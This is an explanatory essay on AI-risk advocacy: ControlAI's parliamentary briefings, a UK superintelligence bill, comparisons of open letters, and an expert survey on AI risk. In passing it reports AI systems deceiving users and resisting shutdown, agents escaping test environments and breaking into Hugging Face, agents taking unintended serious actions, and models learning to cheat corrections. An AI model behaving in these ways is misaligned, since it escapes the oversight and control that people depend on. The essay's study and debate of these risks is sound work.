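García Martínez opens a briefing by showing the parliamentarian the Center for AI Safety's statement and letting them read the list of signatories. If she began by claiming that AI could cause extinction, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove it on her own authority as an adviser from a campaign group. Once the parliamentarian has seen who signed, García Martínez asks what could worry such people, and only then explains how developers train AI systems. Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when a system deceives its users or resists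 being shut down, no engineer programmed it to.

Some object that company chiefs exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She answers that scientists without that motive have given the same warning, including Hinton, who left Google to speak about it, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. She also brings press articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned. In the poll, 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety first. To reject the comparison, a listener has to argue either that those industries are overregulated or that AI is relevantly different.

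This approach relies heavily on the idea that expert agreement persuades people. The briefings can't confirm that idea, because García Martínez used the list of names in every one and so had none without it to compare.

She gives the same message to every party. A campaigner who softens it for one audience will lose people's trust when they notice the inconsistency, and parliamentarians can only pass on arguments that hold up in front of their colleagues. She had expected Labour and Conservative members to respond differently, but their responses depended less on party than on whether they had a background in computing or a child who worked in technology.

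Each briefing should also give lawmakers something to do. Halfway through one explanation, a parliamentarian stopped her and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian added that they could go home very aware and still not know what to do. Since then she has brought up the next step earlier. At the end of a meeting she tries to ask which colleagues might be interested, and if she has trouble reaching them she asks for an introduction. Congressional staff also wanted something they could act on, and asked Wasil for draft legislation.

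By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. That is a very high rate for a political campaign, but these lawmakers had already agreed to spend about 45 minutes on the subject. If, to take an invented figure, one in ten of those she wrote to had agreed to meet, the signers would be about 3% of everyone she contacted. Some may also have signed because it is awkward to refuse a pleasant visitor, although signing meant their names would be published.

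### Why one signature may lead to another

ControlAI says it aims to build common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. García Martínez often uses the phrase more loosely, to mean that many people have heard of the problem, but the stricter meaning better explains why she wanted signatures. Suppose fifty MPs privately worry about superintelligence, but each stays silent because they assume the others would find the worry ridiculous. Briefing them privately might leave them all better informed but still silent. A published list of names lets each MP see that the others are worried and that everyone else can see it too.

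In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how such a group can tip. In his threshold model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts first. That prompts the person with threshold 1 to act, the two of them prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

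A group with almost identical opinions can have the opposite outcome. If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still acts, but nobody else is willing to act after seeing only one person do so, and the total stays at one.

In general, if n people have joined, the next total is F(n), the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. The total grows as long as F(n) is larger than n and stops when the two are equal. In the first group, F(n) is always n + 1, so the total rises until everyone has joined. In the second group, F(1) is 1, so the total stops at one person.

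This is a good reason for patient work at the start. If a campaigner persuaded one more member of the stuck group in person, two people would have joined. Both people with threshold 2 would then follow, and the rest would join after them. A failed campaign might therefore have been one signature short, but a real campaigner can't see anyone's threshold, so can't know this.

García Martínez describes a similar pattern. The first supporters were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to go first. The number then grew steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50 as she gave more briefings. After that, each new signature took less effort because supporters introduced colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and members found it easier to sign once people they trusted had done so.

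It may well have happened that way, but her account doesn't prove the model, because a threshold model can fit almost any growth curve, depending on how the thresholds are spread out. Nobody asked the signatories how many colleagues they had been waiting for. Introductions from supporters also help a campaigner get meetings, which would raise the number of signatures even if none of the signatories had been waiting for colleagues to sign. More constituents were using ControlAI's online tool to write to their MPs, and García Martínez also cites the harm done by sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development as causes. Her briefings had presumably improved as well.

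The published totals only partly support the idea of growth that feeds on itself. By mid-May 2025, one in three of just over 70 lawmakers had become supporters, or about 25. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* put the total at more than 100 by December, a gain of roughly 11 a month. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at "more than 125" at the end of July 2026, a gain of about three a month since December. These are round numbers, and García Martínez's colleagues may have recruited others before May 2025. Even so, signatures seem to have come in more slowly in 2026, although AI was more in the news than ever and well over a thousand parliamentarians had still not signed. ControlAI may have moved its effort to the bill.

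### What the signatures are worth

Unlike Wasil's impressions, ControlAI's main result can be checked, because parliamentarians who didn't mean to sign would have said so. The signatures are a less clear guide to those people's priorities. More than half of the people García Martínez briefed were either peers, who never face an election, or members of the devolved legislatures, who can't vote on a bill at Westminster.

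Supporters also want different things. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean formally recognising superintelligence as a security threat, putting guardrails in place and investing heavily in British AI. A supporter who signed mainly because Britain depends on American and Chinese models has a different worry from one who signed because they fear extinction.

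What some of the supporters did next is better evidence than their signatures. As they learned more, ControlAI began to talk to them about a prohibition, which the statement does not mention. García Martínez reports that MPs called for one in debates and newspaper articles in December 2025, and that members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of which was specifically about an international moratorium. A speech in Parliament takes more effort than a signature and exposes the speaker to challenge, though it is still a public stance rather than action.

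### From a statement to a bill

Ministers were noncommittal at first. In December 2025 the technology department insisted that existing rules covered AI, City AM reported. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told an MP that there was considerable debate about superintelligence but the government had to take the possibility seriously (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

With ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties backed it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, but the government rejected the idea. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sobel argued in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that a kill switch would not be enough, because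 a superintelligence would resist being shut down.

On 8 September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. The bill would also restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to such a system, and promote an international prohibition. Its definition of superintelligence is unusual because it is based on the threat an AI poses to the state, rather than on whether the AI is cleverer than people at nearly everything. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition as AI that can seriously damage British security because it is able to neutralise or get round the human authorities responsible.

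This makes the ban easier to support, since hardly anyone wants such a system, but harder to apply, because a regulator would have to judge what a system could do to the authorities before it was finished. The restrictions on precursors are presumably meant to solve this problem, and they are the part of the bill that could affect ordinary AI companies.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Signing was a greater political risk for Labour MPs than signing the earlier statement, because they were now opposing the government's position rather than reminding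 it of a promise. Fewer people signed than had signed the statement, but ControlAI had been collecting signatures for the statement since 2024, and the two lists may not contain the same people.

The government said the bill was not the right approach, but it was open to narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Ministers did not deny the danger. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan had told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents took serious actions their operators had not intended, including at least one reported by the government's AI Security Institute.

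Without government support, the bill had little chance. The Commons was due to debate it for the first time on 13 November, but bills from individual members rarely become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes such bills mainly as a way to raise awareness and pressure ministers. Sobel seems to have seen his bill in much the same way, writing that it might not produce an international agreement by itself but would force the government to face the threat.

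Other parliamentarians accepted much of the warning but asked for different measures, nearly all of which a politician could support without thinking about extinction. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", which assumes that someone will build it (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). In September a joint committee of MPs and peers, chaired by Sobel himself, proposed a broad AI law and a single regulator to protect human rights. In November the Commons business and science committee went further and called for a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and block the release of a model (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The committee had taken evidence from developers and former employees, and it argued that stronger safeguards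 would give businesses the confidence to use AI.

### What moved the prime minister

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for the compact: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check developers' work, and AI is kept from people who would misuse it.

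This is close to one of the two things the 70 parliamentarians had asked for, an international effort through the G20, but it does not meet their other request. Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI would arguably rule out superintelligence as Sobel's bill defines it. However, he proposed no prohibition, and none of the steps he announced binds an AI company.

ControlAI can claim some part in this. García Martínez had briefed the prime minister's office as well as the parliamentarians, and by autumn Burnham was answering questions about AI risk in the Commons. But he had more immediate reasons to act. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. Attackers using AI tools had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and he told the committee that the national cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks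 in November than in the previous six months combined. He also gave credit to Narayan, whom he had promoted to attend cabinet. He admitted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that he had needed persuading that the cabinet should include an AI minister, and said he was now "extremely relieved" that he had agreed.

The prime minister chose to read aloud a warning from the AI Security Institute, which had written to him that weekend. Its experts believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. This advice came from one official body rather than a long list of signatories. He included the experts' uncertainty when he read out the warning, and it did not stop him from acting.

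## A short statement that many can sign

The AI Security Institute could advise Burnham in its own name. No body speaks for the whole of the wider AI community, so when its members want to warn governments together, someone has to write a text and ask the others to sign. People have done this many times since 2023. Four of the texts are worth comparing because the differences in their wording and signatories bear on whether AI experts can honestly share a message.

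### Agreement on words, on reasons and on action

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what he called "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people accept the same conclusion without agreeing on why. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. People can support the same law because they think humans have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

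Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what follows from it. For instance, many people who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. People can therefore sign the same message while disagreeing about the reasons for it, the action that should follow, or both.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier developers, provides good evidence of this because signatories could add a comment. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, when it had 1,134 signatories and 70 comments. All of them had endorsed one request, that the US government support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

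Their reasons varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI, and thought people had to slow down to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic mentioned jobs, democratic institutions and the environment as well as safety. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the hacking skills of the best models, but feared that even moderately good ones could attack hospitals.

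They also disagreed about what should happen once the tools exist. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called pacing a potentially extreme measure that might never be necessary. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that it could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather people plan it carefully than improvise it in a crisis. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean moving effort into safety research, not doing less research. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but wrote that people needed much more clarity about what pacing meant.

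This is close to Sunstein's endangered-species case. The signatories agreed on one step, building the tools, and left open whether anyone should use them. Only 6% of the signatories chose to comment, so we can see the range of views but not how common each one is.

### The arithmetic of signatures

Suppose a draft statement says that AI could help novices build biological weapons, that AI systems could escape human control, and that governments should order a pause. Suppose also that 80% of researchers accept the first claim, 60% the second and 50% the third (these figures are invented). A researcher can honestly sign only if they accept all three, so at most 50% can sign. The share reaches 50% only if everyone who wants a pause also accepts the other two claims.

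If researchers' views on the three claims are independent, the share who can sign is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. It could be zero, because the 20%, 40% and 50% who reject the respective claims could together include everyone. But people who accept one alarming claim about AI are probably more likely to accept another, so the share would tend to lie between 24% and 50%. If the organisers drop the pause, the share under independence doubles to 48%. If they also drop the claim about human control, it rises to 80%.

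The effect reverses when organisers leave out the reasons and ask only for something that any one of several worries would justify. Suppose 80% of researchers worry about misuse, 60% about loss of control and 50% about a few companies gaining too much power, again independently. Just 4% (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5) have none of these worries, so the other 96% have a reason to sign. But a legislator who reads the names learns only that each signatory has at least one of the three worries, though a quarter of the signatories have all three.

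A statement can include more claims without losing many signatories if hardly anyone disputes them. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that AI labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" ones. At least 91% must have agreed with both. The word "sufficiently" probably made it easier to agree, since each expert could decide what it meant. So a statement's length matters less than how many disputed claims signatories have to accept.

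### Four texts compared

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised two of the four texts, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement.

| Text | Length | Request | Signatures | Notable absences | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | About 600 words | That all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | 31,810 | Most staff of the leading AI labs | A worldwide debate, but no pause |
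| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | 22 words | No specific action; reducing extinction risk "should be a global priority" | More than 350 at launch | Yann LeCun and Meta's other leaders | Campaigners built briefings and surveys around it |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | 30 words, plus a preamble | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" | 71,390 on the statement's own page; 134,015 on the institute's list of open letters | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | No prohibition in the US or Britain by December 2026 |
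| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | About 160 words | That the US government support "an international effort" to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | 1,171 in late July 2026 | Sam Altman; xAI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it almost at once |

The signatories of the pause letter wanted a public and verifiable pause, a government moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly, and safety rules strict enough to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted seven other measures, including new regulators, watermarks and legal liability. Each addition gave somebody another reason not to sign. The organisers soon had to explain, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), that the pause would not stop all AI research or affect products already on the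 market.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that Elon Musk signed the pause letter but few people from the leading labs did. OpenAI's head, Altman, complained that the letter lacked crucial technical detail about where a pause was needed, according to 凤凰网科技's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026). No frontier developer paused. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, credited it with starting a global debate but still described the race to build more powerful systems as out of control and unregulated.

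The pause letter drew 31,810 signatures, while the much shorter extinction statement had only a few hundred at launch. But anyone could sign the letter, whereas the Center for AI Safety mainly sought experts and other prominent people for its statement. Without knowing how many people each organiser asked, we can't use these totals to judge whether a shorter text attracts more signers. It is more useful to look at the people who refused to sign the letter but signed the statement.

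Two months after the pause letter, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or the steps to prevent them. He did not want to push a menu of 30 possible interventions because that "dilutes the message". Even if 95% of experts accepted each measure, only about 21% would accept all 30, assuming their views on each were independent.

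The order in which people signed may also have helped. The centre first showed the sentence to a few famous researchers, including Hinton. The sentence then spread to the AI labs, where some employees signed. Anyone waiting for respected colleagues to sign first, as in Granovetter's threshold model, would have found those colleagues' names already there. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories also included professors at Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

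The statement left out remedies, but some signatories proposed their own elsewhere. A week before it was published, Altman and two colleagues suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy. A legislator who read only the statement would not have learned about this proposal or whether the other signatories supported it.

**The superintelligence statement.** Without its preamble, this statement is only eight words longer than the extinction statement, but it calls for a ban. The heads of the three companies who had signed the extinction statement in 2023 did not sign this one when it appeared in October 2025. That is hardly surprising, since many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence, according to the preamble.

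The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence appealed to a wider range of people outside the industry. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Steve Bannon, once a strategist for Trump, signed alongside Prince Harry and Hinton. Five Nobel laureates also signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The preamble probably helped, because it lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security threats and extinction, and a signatory could support the ban because of any one of them.

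The signature count is less informative than it looks. The Future of Life Institute announced in its newsletter that the statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day. The statement's own page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of its open letters shows 134,015. The two totals may come from different dates or ways of counting. This difference probably matters less to a legislator than that Bannon and a group of Nobel laureates want the same law.

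**Pacing the Frontier.** By July 2026 the heads of several frontier developers were saying publicly that AI might have to slow down, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. The statement was still cautious. It asked for the means to control the pace of "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they didn't want a pause. Comments from the signatories show that at least some of them did want a slowdown.

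In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identifies several choices that made the letter easy to sign. The drafters separated preparing to act from acting. They wrote about "pacing" rather than a pause or a shutdown, and didn't spell out the worst dangers. They also presented the request as an extension of existing work on monitoring new models, which he thinks was meant to appeal to the White House. He would have preferred a blunter letter, but thinks it went about as far as it could without losing many signatories.

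The list included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, joined soon afterwards but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse (Financial Express, *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’ before Altman’s White House meet*). By 2 August the list had 1,324 names (Willison, 2026).

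Nearly half of the signatories on akrolsmir's copy of the list (533 of 1,134) worked for Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some Google signatories worked elsewhere in the company. Across the three companies, about 4% of employees had signed within a day. The others may have disagreed, not seen the text, or preferred not to take a public stance.

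At least seven of the signatories had also signed the extinction statement, including Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed in 2023 as professors at Berkeley and in 2026 as vice-presidents at Meta and Google. A decision-maker who treats the two statements as separate evidence of expert concern would be counting some people twice.

Altman did not sign the 2026 text, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said the company agreed with many of the text's principles, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. OpenAI's involvement makes the text less independent of the companies than its description as a statement from employees suggests, and makes the endorsements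 from OpenAI and Anthropic less surprising. Meta declined to comment for Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* (2026).

The request soon raised the question of who should act first. The employees had turned to the US government because competition kept each company from slowing down alone. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI adopted the phrase "pace the frontier" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), but called on the companies to coordinate. State lawmakers could hardly organise an international effort themselves. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American competition law may treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as an illegal restriction of output.

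A lawsuit already accuses four AI companies of something similar, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The newsletter suggests that the White House accord of 29 September could help, because it provides for the companies to meet regularly on safety standards. Thezvi's *AI #196* notes that in November OpenAI published figures on how well its models had learned to predict text during training, and proposed using this as a measure for pacing. This is at least a proposal for one of the technical tools the employees wanted, though it came from a company rather than the government-backed effort they had requested.

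### What a signature commits someone to

The third premise of the argument for a shared message is that AI experts can agree on a short text without misstating what they believe. The extinction statement meets this condition fairly easily, because "should be a global priority" doesn't commit signatories to any particular probability, cause or policy. Even someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can sign sincerely, since a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths means an average of 80 million deaths. A biologist who fears an engineered pandemic and a computer scientist who fears a superintelligence with the wrong goals can both sign.

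But the same freedom limits what a reader can conclude from the names. A legislator can infer that the signatories take extinction seriously and want more effort to prevent it, but not that they think it likely, expect it soon or would support any particular bill. In Sunstein's terms, they agree on a principle and leave its application open. Pacing the Frontier is more useful here because it names a government and something for that government to do, even if nobody has settled which tools to use.

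A statement can also be true and still understate what many of its signatories believe. Mowshowitz reproduces Nate Soares's clause-by-clause comments on Pacing the Frontier, which refers to buying time to "address emerging risks". Soares suspects that readers think of models escaping their test environments, as OpenAI's had just done, while some signatories have in mind machines that replace humanity. He proposed saying that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that this was better, but thought far fewer people would have signed a statement containing the word "stop". He defended the original wording, which he described as deliberately ambiguous.

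Gao thinks people must slow the race to survive, but the text he signed says only that society "may need the option to buy time". Signing it was consistent with his view, since anyone who believes the stronger claim can accept the weaker one. But a decision-maker who reads only the shared text sees wording that the least worried signatory could accept, and so underestimates how worried Gao is.

So the third premise holds only for modest messages. Organisers could make such messages more informative by asking each signatory for a probability and a preferred policy, and publishing the spread of answers next to the names. The comments on Pacing the Frontier partly do this, but few legislators will read 70 comments. Some people who would sign the text might refuse to give a probability, which may be why organisers don't ask for one.

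### Making the concern easier to voice

The Center for AI Safety said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of AI, and that it wanted its sentence to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts were worried. It never presented the sentence as a policy proposal. Hendrycks told Roose that even people within the AI community wrongly thought there were only a handful of "doomers", when many had the same worries in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. On this defence, the signatories' disagreement about nearly everything else is no objection. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule needed to know that Hinton and Altman were worried too, whatever either wanted Congress to do.

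Later organisers shared this aim. The Future of Life Institute wrote that its 2025 statement was meant to create common knowledge of opposition to a rush to superintelligence, and Schulman said he signed in 2026 for the sake of common knowledge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented on the 2026 text that coordination becomes possible once people in China, in the United States and at the various labs all see that the others also want to slow down. That would require Chinese developers to make their views as visible as those of the Western employees who signed.

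The extinction statement at least gave people something to cite, and Wasil and García Martínez both cited it in their meetings. The British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's text could also point to a list of respected people instead of defending the idea themselves.

The statement was only partly responsible for people in AI speaking publicly about the risks, because some had already begun to. By the end of May 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed the pause letter, Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and Altman had warned a Senate committee that the technology could go "quite wrong". Millions of people had also started using chatbots. Without the statement, some of its signatories would presumably still have spoken up, though perhaps later and one at a time.

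Its success looks more limited inside the companies. On the July 2026 list that akrolsmir copied, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, or 24%, were anonymous, although the text was mild and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it. Some may value their privacy, and others may still think it risky to be seen agreeing. An anonymous signature does little to reassure a nervous colleague, who can't tell whether it belongs to someone they respect. The drafters also left out the word "extinction", which the heads of three of these companies had endorsed in 2023. By 2026 an employee could use that word in a personal comment or a speech, but including it in a text that a thousand colleagues had to agree on would apparently still have lost too many signatures.

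## What AI researchers disagree about

Some people didn't sign these lists because they feared what colleagues would think, but others believe the warning is wrong. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, what kind of thing AI is, which harms to address first, what governments should do and whose motives to trust. A shared message can bridge some of these disagreements far more easily than others.

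### How likely a catastrophe is

Individual estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025).

A sentence without a probability, such as the extinction statement, can cover most of that range. Two people who give the same probability may still disagree about nearly all the reasoning behind it. Suppose one researcher is 90% sure that AI will surpass humans within ten years, and sees a 2% chance that people would then lose control of it. Another sees only a 3% chance that AI will surpass humans, but a 60% chance that it would escape control if it did. Both put the overall chance of losing control at 1.8%. The first would want to know whether the safeguards work, while the second would want governments to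 watch for signs of unexpectedly fast progress. A legislator who hears only "1.8%" can't tell whether to fund tests of the safeguards or monitoring of AI progress.

LeCun doesn't share any such agreement. He won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he started the company AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Someone with that view can't honestly call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, even if the organisers make the text very short.

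### A tool or an agent

Many of these estimates depend on whether advanced AI will remain a tool that people control or become an agent with aims of its own. Severin Field surveyed AI experts to find out what they believe about this and why. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn connections and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his study. About 10% responded, for a total of 111 people. About 66% of them were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

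The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The table shows seven of the nine results.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
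| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
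| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The answers formed two clusters. People with what Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" view tend to think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off and that others exaggerate the risks. They also tend to prefer building AGI sooner. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view tend to expect AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. These are tendencies rather than separate camps, since Field counted beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak.

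The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation. They differ much more on whether people could still turn it off and whether existing methods can produce AGI. An academic may therefore accept much of the theory about dangerous agents and still not worry, because they think such agents are far away or easy to stop. This comparison is fragile because the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

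The survey also shows that people can agree with a mild statement while rejecting the message it seems to convey. 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements, assuming the same people answered both questions. The two views are compatible, because a person can think a danger deserves attention but less than it gets. But quoting only the 77% would give a legislator the wrong idea of what these experts think.

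### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. A third had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests) or knew it only by name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people) and 63% for instrumental convergence (the idea that an AI with almost any goal would seek things such as its own survival). Many respondents were also unfamiliar with harder terms from their own field, such as Markov random fields, a statistical tool that 41% had never heard of or knew only by name.

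People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises. If he is right, teaching could largely settle the AI community's disagreement, and the community might soon be able to say much more in a shared message.

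But there are good reasons to doubt this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that only about 5% (the square of −0.23) of the variation in one answer is associated with the other. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and some make it their job. Field's questions tested vocabulary rather than understanding. Since 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and 63% didn't really know the term, at least 14% accepted much of the idea without knowing its name. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could just as easily blame their worry on a lack of engineering knowledge.

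A better test is to give people the arguments and see if they change their minds. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a comparison text, a *Wired* article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

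Respondents moved slightly towards concern after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the dramatic warning did about as well as the *Wired* article. Russell's excerpt was rated the most plausible. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. A reading of less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for a course. Still, this was the only part of the survey that could have shown that arguments change experts' minds, and it did not show that. The self-described experts at Harvard also barely changed their views after an hour of discussion.

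Some of the objections were also informed. Two respondents complained that the material they read extrapolated from past trends as if nothing could interrupt them. They may be wrong about AI, but defining the terms for them wouldn't change their minds. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the disagreement and is only correlated with much of the rest.

LeCun, who knows the subject well, told Forlini in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face. He blamed the "leaky" test environment and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. People who see AI as an agent interpret the same breach as a system pursuing its task by means that nobody wanted.

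An agent that follows its instructions too single-mindedly inside a badly built enclosure is both a design failure and an example of the danger that Christiano describes. He and LeCun mainly disagree about whether better enclosures will keep working as agents become more capable. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable", while Christiano expects developers' corrections to teach some models to cheat more cleverly. Both could still honestly sign a demand that companies contain their agents securely, provided it left out any claim about whether an agent has aims of its own.

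### Which harms come first

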